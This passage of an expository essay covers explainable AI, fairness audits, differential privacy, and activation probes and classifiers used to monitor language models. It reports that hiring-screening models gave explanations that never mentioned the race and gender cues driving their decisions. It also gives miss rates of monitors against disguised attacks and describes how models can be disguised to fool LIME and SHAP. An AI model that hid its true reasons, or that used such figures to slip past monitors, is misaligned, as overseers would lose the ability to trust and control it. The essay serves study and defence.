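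Other clinical research is mixed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that explanations affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It describes an experiment on skin diseases in which lay people became more prone to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI had the most consistent effects, rather than whether the AI's advice came with an explanation.

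### Explanations in a moving car

Driving leaves very little time for anyone to use an explanation. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator had been looking at her phone, and an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. No explanation could have helped by then, but an alert five seconds earlier, even without an explanation, might have saved the woman's life by making the operator look up.

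Explanations also take time to hear or read. The emergency brake in the earlier example needs almost 24 metres to stop a car from 50 km/h on a wet road. A ten-word spoken sentence lasts about four seconds, during which the car travels 56 metres. Reading the sentence on a screen might take two seconds, but the driver would cover 28 metres without watching the road.

The content of a message also matters. Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulator with automatic braking in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015). Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", drove better and preferred the messages. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the experience. Outside a simulator, an annoyed driver can switch the messages off.

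### When an explanation is worth checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that the main condition for explanations to improve decisions is that they help a person verify the answer. "Obstacle ahead" is useful because a driver can check it by looking at the road. A highlighted path through a large maze is also useful because checking the path is much easier than finding the exit.

Such an explanation does not have to be faithful. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit another way. Conversely, a heat map may show exactly which part of an X-ray influenced a network, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that part shows pneumonia. Audits are different because an unfaithful explanation can hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

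The person must also know enough to do the checking. A chemist can check the steps of a chemical calculation, but someone who has forgotten most of her school chemistry can only judge whether it sounds right. For her, a link to a reliable source may be more useful than a better argument.

Even an easy check takes time, which matters most when errors are rare. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and each check takes a minute, an operator spends nearly 17 hours on checks for each error she can find. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of how people weigh effort against benefit implies that many would stop checking, and that the temptation to stop grows as models improve. Warning people about this may not be enough. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still relied too much on a language model's diagnoses.

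### Oversight aids that need no explanation

A warning that the model is uncertain is quicker to read than an explanation. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's confidence did about as well as those who also saw explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes other studies in which uncertainty warnings reduced overreliance, although some kinds of warning slowed people down without reliably improving appropriate reliance. Such warnings cannot help when the model is confident but wrong.

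Software can also use the model's confidence to decide when to involve a person. Cohen and colleagues evaluated a rule that accepted the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when the model gave it a much higher probability than the next most likely answer, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent, but they calculated this from existing answers without anyone using the rule during the experiment.

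Varshney recommends abstention, or the reject option, in which a system withholds doubtful advice instead of labelling it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention with 259 clinicians treating hypothetical patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. On cases where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

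It also changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. They more often failed to give a needed treatment, which may be more dangerous in this illness than giving an unnecessary one. Perhaps some took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The test also favored abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a hospital's software would have to guess which ones to hide.

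A second reader can catch errors without an explanation of the first judgement. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the improvement did not come from the allocation of readers alone.

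A second reader adds less protection if she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, because both readers may then follow the same wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

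Hospitals could require doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance, but people disliked them. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the methods also made people accept correct advice less often. Like an explanation, each method can improve how often doctors reject wrong advice but worsen how often they accept correct advice, or the reverse, so a hospital needs to measure both rates before choosing a method.

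### Learning and accountability

A defender of explanations could reply that most of these experiments test only whether people make better decisions at the time. Bansal and colleagues list other uses for explanations, including teaching people a task, helping developers debug models and meeting legal requirements. A trainee radiologist might learn from an explanation and read the next scan better without help. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge their 2026 estimates do not establish effects on learning or on how well people keep their skills.

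Skills matter for safety because a person who cannot do a task without an AI is in a poor position to oversee the AI. In a study published in 2025, doctors at four Polish clinics who were working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It also did not test whether explanations would have prevented the fall. To find out, researchers would have to train some doctors with explanations and others without, then test both groups with the AI switched off.

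Explanations can also help investigators establish why something went wrong and who was responsible, but they can shift blame unfairly. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. If a hospital shows a doctor an explanation with every recommendation, the hospital may later argue that she saw the reasons and approved the recommendation, even if she had only ten seconds to read them.

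Investigators can use an explanation that the doctor did not see when she made the decision. A hospital could save the inputs and the model version, and produce an explanation only when someone reviews the case. That way, the explanation could not make the doctor more willing to accept wrong advice. But it would have to be faithful, because an investigator who is misled about the cause of an error may fix the wrong part of the system.

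## Bias and privacy

Someone who reviews decisions one at a time will rarely notice bias, however good the explanations are. If a bank refuses one woman a loan, the refusal may look reasonable, and a pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of refusals. Leaks of personal data are even harder to see, because an output can reveal something about the people in the training data without containing anything that looks private. Engineers can measure and limit both harms without explaining the model, although many researchers recommend explanations as a remedy for bias.

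### Measuring bias from outcomes

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide whom to interview, and it selects 50 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women. The ratio of the two selection rates is

30% / 50% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. With the men's rate at 50 percent, the women's would have to be at least 40 percent. The employer needs only the decisions and each applicant's sex to calculate the ratio, so the method is the same for a short list of rules and a large neural network. The sample must be large enough, because selecting three women out of ten and five men out of ten also gives a ratio of 0.6, but that difference could easily be chance.

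A low ratio doesn't prove that the model is unfair. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes several standards that researchers use. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires the model to select the same share of qualified applicants in each group, and the same share of unqualified ones. Calibration requires a predicted probability to match the true frequency in every group. In general, no model can meet all of these standards at once. Suppose a job needs a welding certificate, which half of the men and 30 percent of the women have. A model that selects exactly the certificate holders satisfies equalized odds, yet its ratio is 0.6. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to turn away men with the certificate or interview women without it. The employer could also ask whether the job needs the certificate.

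Engineers can also narrow a gap without knowing what causes it. They can alter the training data so that it carries less information about sex, penalise unequal outcomes during training, or change the cut-off score afterwards. Changing the cut-off is the simplest method, but American law forbids employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests. Making a model fairer does not always make it less accurate. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a model built for hiring and concluded that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair.

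Another behavioural test is to change the name on an application from a man's to a woman's and run the model again. This can detect unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants, even when men and women are selected at the same overall rate.

### Differential privacy

A membership inference attack is the standard way to test whether a model leaks its training data. The attacker already has someone's record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that the record was included reveals the person's diagnosis. Such attacks can work because models often make more confident predictions for records in their training data.

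Differential privacy limits what any attack of this kind can achieve. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training with added noise, and let x and y be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The parameter ε bounds how much any one person's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is close to zero, the procedure behaves almost exactly as it would have without that person's record.

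A classroom survey shows how this works. A teacher wants to know how many students have cheated, and asks each to toss a coin in secret. Students who get heads answer truthfully, and the others toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A student who has cheated then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves that a student cheated, but the teacher can still estimate the share who did, because the expected share of "yes" answers is a quarter plus half that share.

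The definition also limits an attacker's certainty. If the attacker starts with even odds that someone was in the data, the probability can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

| ε | Largest possible ratio, e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But a developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε has promised very little.

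To train a neural network privately, developers limit how far each example can move the model in one step and add random noise to every step. The privacy guarantee usually includes a second, very small parameter, δ, which is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for small groups. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that private training hurt a face classifier's accuracy more on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. Efforts to reduce bias can also reduce privacy, because an employer must record applicants' race to calculate a selection ratio by race.

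### Tracing a gap to its cause

The employer can see from a ratio of 0.6 that there is a gap, but not which part of the model to change. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between two groups among the model's features. In the interview example, the method might attribute 14 of the 20 percentage points to career breaks, 4 to degree subject and 2 to everything else. The employer could then check whether career breaks predict how well people do the job. If they don't, it could drop that feature and retrain the model.

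Career breaks would be a proxy here, a feature that partly stands in for sex because more women than men have them. An employer who knew only the ratio might have tried deleting sex from the data, but that would not have closed the gap.

A cruder method compares each feature's average SHAP value for men and women. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that equal averages are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. Suppose every man scores 0.5, while half of the women score 0.2 and half 0.8. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.6 selects half of the women and none of the men. Selection rates can also be equal when the features' averages differ. For example, career breaks might lower women's scores by 0.1 on average while degree subject raises them by the same amount, leaving the selection rates equal.

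*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* argues that this second kind of model can still be biased, because outcome measures ignore how it reaches its predictions. That seems right for at least some applicants. A woman with a career break and no favoured degree loses points for the break, and the points other women gain for their degrees don't make up for her loss.

### Language models that screen job applicants

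In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied the same problem using a behavioural test, written explanations and a change to the model's internals. They asked language models which candidates to interview, using real information technology CVs with the names changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

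These instructions kept the gaps close to zero when the prompts were simple. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and the largest average gap in the study was 12. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The gaps stayed a similar size when the researchers deleted Meta's remarks about diversity, which had seemed an obvious cause.

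A gap of 12 percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the rates. Rates of 18 and 30 percent give a ratio of 0.6, which fails, while rates of 68 and 80 percent give 0.85, which passes.

Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specially trained to reason, on 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed its decision. It never mentioned either. A recruiter who read these explanations one by one would have found ordinary remarks about experience and skills, and no reason to suspect bias.

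For the open models, Karvonen and Marks could also edit the activations. They averaged a model's activations over examples about Black people and over examples about White people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read each CV, they moved every activation to a neutral point along each direction:

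v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented examples.

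The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 percentage points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 (Gemma-3 12B). An employer that rents a commercial model can't make this edit because it has no access to the model's activations. The experiment was simpler than real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description. The models are also now more than a year old.

Karvonen and Marks found the gap by changing candidates' names, and they tested their fix the same way. The fix relied on interpretability, but they only needed to know where a model represented race and gender, not how it evaluated candidates.

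### Innocent-looking explanations

The models in the hiring study gave misleading explanations without being asked to, but a company with something to hide could also produce them on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised models that decided purely by race or gender so that both methods produced innocent-looking explanations. The disguise worked because LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial variations that often look unlike any real person, so the model can behave differently on them than on real applicants. LIME's explanations ranked an irrelevant feature first in every test case on two of the three datasets, while SHAP was harder to fool.

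An auditor could easily have exposed these models by collecting their decisions and comparing selection rates between groups, without needing any explanation of the models' decisions. The original models never gave one group the favourable outcome, so their ratio of selection rates was zero. The disguised versions made the same decisions as the originals in at least 75 percent of real cases, so the gap between groups would still have been very large.

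Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this kind of deception "fairwashing" in 2019. A common form uses a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that a company can choose a surrogate that matches most of the original model's predictions but looks fairer, and present it as the explanation.

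A true explanation can still be selective, because one decision usually has many valid counterfactuals. Suppose a bank would have approved a woman's loan if she had owed £6,000 less, and would also have approved it if she had been a man. The bank has an obvious interest in telling her only about the debt.

Researchers have made some progress on detecting manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* concludes that, in general, nobody can completely rule out fairwashing. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains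 possible even when the public can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. Auditors should therefore calculate the rates themselves, from decisions about real people that the company did not select.

### Do explanations make AI fairer?

The review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainable AI "strongly supports the fairness principle". It cites a study of models that predict whether young offenders will commit another crime. LIME showed that the models relied largely on facts about the offenders that could not change, which is useful for a developer to know.

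*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined claims in 175 articles that explanations make AI fairer. The articles often didn't specify which kind of fairness they meant, how the explanation would improve it, or who would benefit. The broadest claim, that explanations are necessary or sufficient for fairness, is false, because selection rates can show that a model meets a fairness standard without any explanation, and a perfectly transparent rule can still discriminate.

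It is a mistake to treat a low importance score for race or sex as proof that a model treats groups equally. Deck and colleagues explain that a model with a low score can still discriminate through proxies such as career breaks, and that a fair model may have a high score because it needs information about a group to treat its members fairly. For example, students from richer families can afford coaching and can retake an admissions test, so the same test score may not mean the same thing in every group. A model that ignores this could underestimate the poorer students.

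Deck and colleagues also identify a form of unfairness in which rejected people from one group must change more than those from another to get a different decision. Explanations can help to measure this, but selection rates miss it. For example, a bank might approve equal shares of men and women, while a typical rejected man would need to owe £2,000 less to get a loan and a typical rejected woman £6,000 less. Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another, which is unfair in itself if people rely on them to contest decisions.

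In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested three of the claimed benefits on models that detect hate speech. They replaced words such as "Muslim" with words for another group and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether 16 versions of feature attribution gave the original word a high score when the change was large.

The best versions were good at finding biased predictions. In one test with 4,000 predictions, a gradient method flagged the half that depended most on words about race. Swapping the racial group changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the rest. Qwen3-4B, a language model asked to judge the same predictions, did much worse. It labeled only 86 of them as biased, and those were less biased on average than the others.

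The researchers also used explanations in training, adding a penalty for relying on words about race, gender or religion. This reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. The better attribution methods could still find biased predictions afterwards, although penalising explanations could have produced models that only looked fair. Methods that use a network's attention weights became much less reliable.

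However, no attribution method consistently matched swapping the words on a validation set and measuring the change when the task was to choose the fairest of several models. The explanations also often took more computing. This weakens the first result too, because the researchers used word swaps to determine which predictions were biased, and a developer who can swap words may not need the explanation. Attribution has a clearer advantage where nobody knows what to swap, for instance when dialect or a postcode reveals someone's background.

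Deck and colleagues distinguish a model's fairness from people's impression of its fairness, which can improve even if the model becomes no fairer. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports experiments in which 818 people without expertise studied charts of how models behaved. Making a model less biased raised their trust by 0.44 standard deviations, while changing a chart so that the same model merely looked less biased raised it by 0.19. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a similar danger from adding material such as accuracy statistics to an explanation. Those statistics are a poor reason to think a model is fair, because a model can be accurate overall and still discriminate.

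Explanations designed to expose bias look more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with advice from an AI, and some also received explanations that highlighted racial bias in the advice. The explanations slightly improved the participants' decisions, but racial bias remained larger than bias by sex, which the explanations did not mention.

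### What explanations reveal about training data

An explanation that helps an applicant understand a model also gives an attacker more information about the model and sometimes about the people in its training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measured this with membership inference attacks. Half of the records tested had been in the training data, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

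The main attack used gradients, classing a record as a member of the training set if its gradient varied little from feature to feature. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples affect the output less, and their gradients are smaller and vary less across features.

The attack did better than guessing on shopping records and on records of hospital stays in Texas. It failed on two sets of photographs, on diabetes records and on census data. The diabetes and census models were about as accurate on new cases as on their training data, so there was little memorisation to detect. The Texas model was correct on 98 percent of its training cases but only 52 percent of new ones. Avoiding such overfitting, which is good practice anyway, also protects privacy here.

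An explanation may add little privacy risk if the service already releases detailed information about its predictions. When Shokri and colleagues gave their attack explanations along with the model's predicted probabilities or its loss on each record, it did no better than with the most informative of these alone. Explanations are therefore a greater concern for a service that otherwise releases only its final answer.

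Attacks on LIME explanations did no better than guessing, but these experiments were small, and the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data at that size. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME leaks little because it tests the model on artificial inputs unlike the training data. Slack and colleagues had exploited this difference to hide discrimination. If a model has memorised its training cases, a faithful explanation ought to reflect this, so LIME may protect privacy partly because it describes the model badly.

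Explanations that show influential training examples pose the greatest privacy risk, because they reveal actual records. Shokri and colleagues requested the five most influential records behind each prediction. The explanation included the person's own record for 63 percent of the diabetes patients in the training data and 21 percent of the people in the census data. In an experiment with pictures of dogs and fish, they recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training images. The ventilator team used such explanations within its own project, which is a reasonable precaution.

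Unusual people were often more exposed, because a model is more likely to memorise a case that resembles few others. Every diabetes patient under ten appeared in the explanation of their own prediction, although each training set had only about four such children. In the census data, however, Black people were exposed less often than average. A hospital that published such explanations to show that it treats minorities fairly could still reveal their records.

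### What private explanations cost

Differential privacy can protect explanations because its guarantee survives any further processing. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) points out that explanations extracted from a privately trained model therefore have the same guarantee as the model. This holds only if the explanation method never accesses the original data.

In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) show why that condition matters. They attacked a model that predicts from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open. Access to counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. Private training with ε = 1 lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 82 percent, and counterfactuals still made the attack more successful. With ε = 3, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27 to 79 percent.

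Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that explanations can undermine differential privacy, but their privacy guarantee never covered the counterfactual explanations, because they trained the model with differential privacy and built the explanation method on the raw data. Their experiment is better evidence about a mistake developers could easily make than about a limit of differential privacy.

The size of the leak is also uncertain. An accuracy of 27 percent is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on an even mix of members and outsiders, so these figures are hard to compare with those of Shokri and colleagues. In the attack on the ordinary model, counterfactuals raised precision (the share of records identified as members that were in fact members) only from 70 to 71 percent.

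Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private training barely affected the quality of counterfactuals, measured by the size of the proposed change and the number of features involved. Neither measure shows whether a person would find the advice useful. Other explanation methods can lose more quality. *DeepLeak* (2026), which examined 15 explanation methods, cites earlier work in which differential privacy made explanations less faithful. It proposes protecting the explanations themselves so that the model loses no accuracy.

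*TIER* (2026) takes a similar approach, training the model so that explanations for members and outsiders look alike. The attacks then did no better than guessing, and the model's accuracy changed little. But on one measure of faithfulness, where 1 is the best possible score, the average scores fell from between 0.02 and 0.11 to between −0.07 and 0.04. By this measure, the explanations had hardly been faithful before, and they became about as informative as random ones. A bank could achieve the same privacy without misleading its customers by giving no explanation.

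*TIER* reports better accuracy than differentially private training, but the comparison used ε = 100, for which e^ε is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A guarantee that loose provides almost no formal protection, although the noise may still hinder some attacks. *TIER* offers no differential privacy guarantee, so a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

Developers can also limit who receives explanations. The right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision is about, and a bank that explains each refusal only to the applicant gives an attacker very little useful information. A public service that explains any input, as often as anyone asks, is much easier to attack. Access is harder to limit for auditors, because they may need thousands of explanations to find a proxy. A bank could let them work on its premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only their totals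 for each group.

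## Monitoring and steering a model

Audits and selection rates show how a model has behaved in the past, but a company whose model answers millions of people also needs to catch dangerous requests and actions as they happen. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. When a monitor detects a problem, it can trigger an automatic safeguard, such as a refusal, or refer the case to a person for review.

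Some monitors are language models that read a conversation, or the reasoning another model writes before it answers. Others are probes, which read the monitored model's activations. Engineers who know which activations are associated with a behaviour can also change them to steer the model.

### Building a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google now uses probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

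The researchers first collected labelled prompts. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack requests. The harmless prompts included ordinary coding and chat, and questions that only resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The researchers ran each prompt through Gemini and recorded the activations at a layer in the middle of the network, which are a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

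They then fitted a classifier to these activations. The simplest kind gives each token a score and takes the average:

s = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

Here n is the number of tokens, and each x is the activation for one token. Training adjusts w and b until attacks score high and harmless prompts score low.

The next step was to choose a threshold. A low one produces many false alarms, and a high one misses attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of prompts. The weights were 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question, and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. Varshney had complained that ordinary loss functions leave out such judgements about which mistakes matter most. When a new prompt scores above the threshold, the probe raises an alarm and the software can intervene before Gemini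 answers.

### Why most alarms can be false

The weight of 50 looks extreme, but attacks are rare. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests caught 91.4 percent of short attack requests and raised false alarms on only 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million requests, the results would be:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
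|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 91 | 6,999 |

Only about one alarm in 78 would be real. In general, if r is the share of requests that are attacks, c the share of attacks the probe catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, 77 times lower than the measured rate.

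If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 7,000 harmless requests in every million. If people spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 590 hours to find 91 attacks. After dozens of false alarms in a row, they might well dismiss a real one.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. Checking the alarms with a second monitor that uses more compute usually works better. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to read and judge requests, it raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of ordinary coding requests and caught the same share of short attacks as the probe. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, checking all 7,090 alarms would leave about 84 attacks and 21 harmless requests flagged. The real result would probably be worse, because a harmless request that triggers one monitor may also trigger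 the other.

### Accuracy and cost in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language models that read only the text, using test prompts that differed on purpose from the training prompts:

| Monitor | What it reads | Weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | Activations | 2.64% | 3.0% |
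| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Text | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Simple averaging probe | Activations | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The selected probe was slightly less accurate than the two best text readers, but it took less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run because Gemini has to calculate the activations anyway. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This arrangement had a lower error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap.

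The simple probe's failure on long prompts is an example of distribution shift, which worries safety engineers. Its developers trained it on short prompts, and a short passage hardly affects the average over a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Both kinds of monitor did much worse on requests that an automated attacker had disguised. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent, so neither is enough against a determined attacker.

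Anthropic had a similar experience with its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used language models to screen prompts and replies for material about weapons of mass destruction. The system increased computing costs by 23 percent and, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the share of requests Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement in which a probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply. If the score is high enough, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers tested this on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the Haiku model,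 and the system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal.

The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent says little about probes. Cunningham and colleagues also report results for several versions of the system:

| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, text only | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
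| Two stages, text only | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Adding the probe cut the cost to an eighth, but the text-only version refused slightly fewer requests. The probe version may also be harder to break, but the evidence for this is weak, because at the text-only version's rate testers would have found only one or two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. The refusal rates also don't show how many refusals were correct, since nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous.

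Probes may still detect something that text readers miss. On a collection of earlier attacks, a probe combined with a text reader did better than two text readers combined, because the two text readers' scores were more correlated with each other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes a demanding test for AI agents, in which activations must improve on the predictions a capable observer could make from the same visible history. A probe that fails this test could still be worth using because it takes little compute, but it would not reveal anything hidden from such an observer.

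### Detection without explanation

A probe produces a score, such as 0.97, without an explanation. The score might reflect the purpose of a request or only words that are common in attacks. The selected probe in the Gemini study flagged 6.7 percent of harmless short questions about security, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary coding, so vocabulary or subject matter probably affects the score. Having a model read the text does not solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1 percent of the same questions.

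A safety engineer can accept a monitor that gives no reasons. She needs to know how many attacks it misses, how many false alarms it raises, how much it costs to run, and whether these figures hold when the traffic changes. If the answers are good, she could use the probe as evidence in a safety case. The same probe achieves almost nothing by the standards of explainable AI, because it doesn't help anyone understand Gemini's decisions. A student whose coursework question triggers a refusal gets no explanation to challenge, and an engineer who wants to fix the false alarm has to guess what caused it.

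*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined three tools that describe a model's activations in text. A simple probe could find information in the activations about whether the model had used a hint, but none of the tools turned that information into text a monitor could use. The tools' descriptions of the same activation also had little in common. The study recommends judging such tools by what a monitor can do with their descriptions, regardless of how plausible the descriptions look.

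Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that would show why it flagged a reply. It would break the model's activations into labelled features and trace how these affect one another, and a second model would inspect the resulting diagram while the first wrote its reply. If the diagram showed features about explosives leading to a dangerous instruction, the system would pause the reply and show the diagram to a person. The system is an illustration and has not been tested. Its designers would still have to decide which of millions of features to watch and how to avoid false alarms on legitimate questions, such as a chemistry student's. Tracing a diagram for every token would presumably also take far more computation than running a probe.

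### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The usual way to find one is to take the difference between two averages, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Suppose researchers have k pairs of texts, in which one text shows the behaviour they want and the other the behaviour they don't. They run each text through the model and record its activation at a chosen layer. The vector is

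v = average of wanted activations − average of unwanted activations

While the model writes a reply, they replace each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α controls the strength of the change. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the wanted texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), their average is (5, 2). If the unwanted texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), their average is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), so steering raises the first number and leaves the second alone. With α at 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 2).

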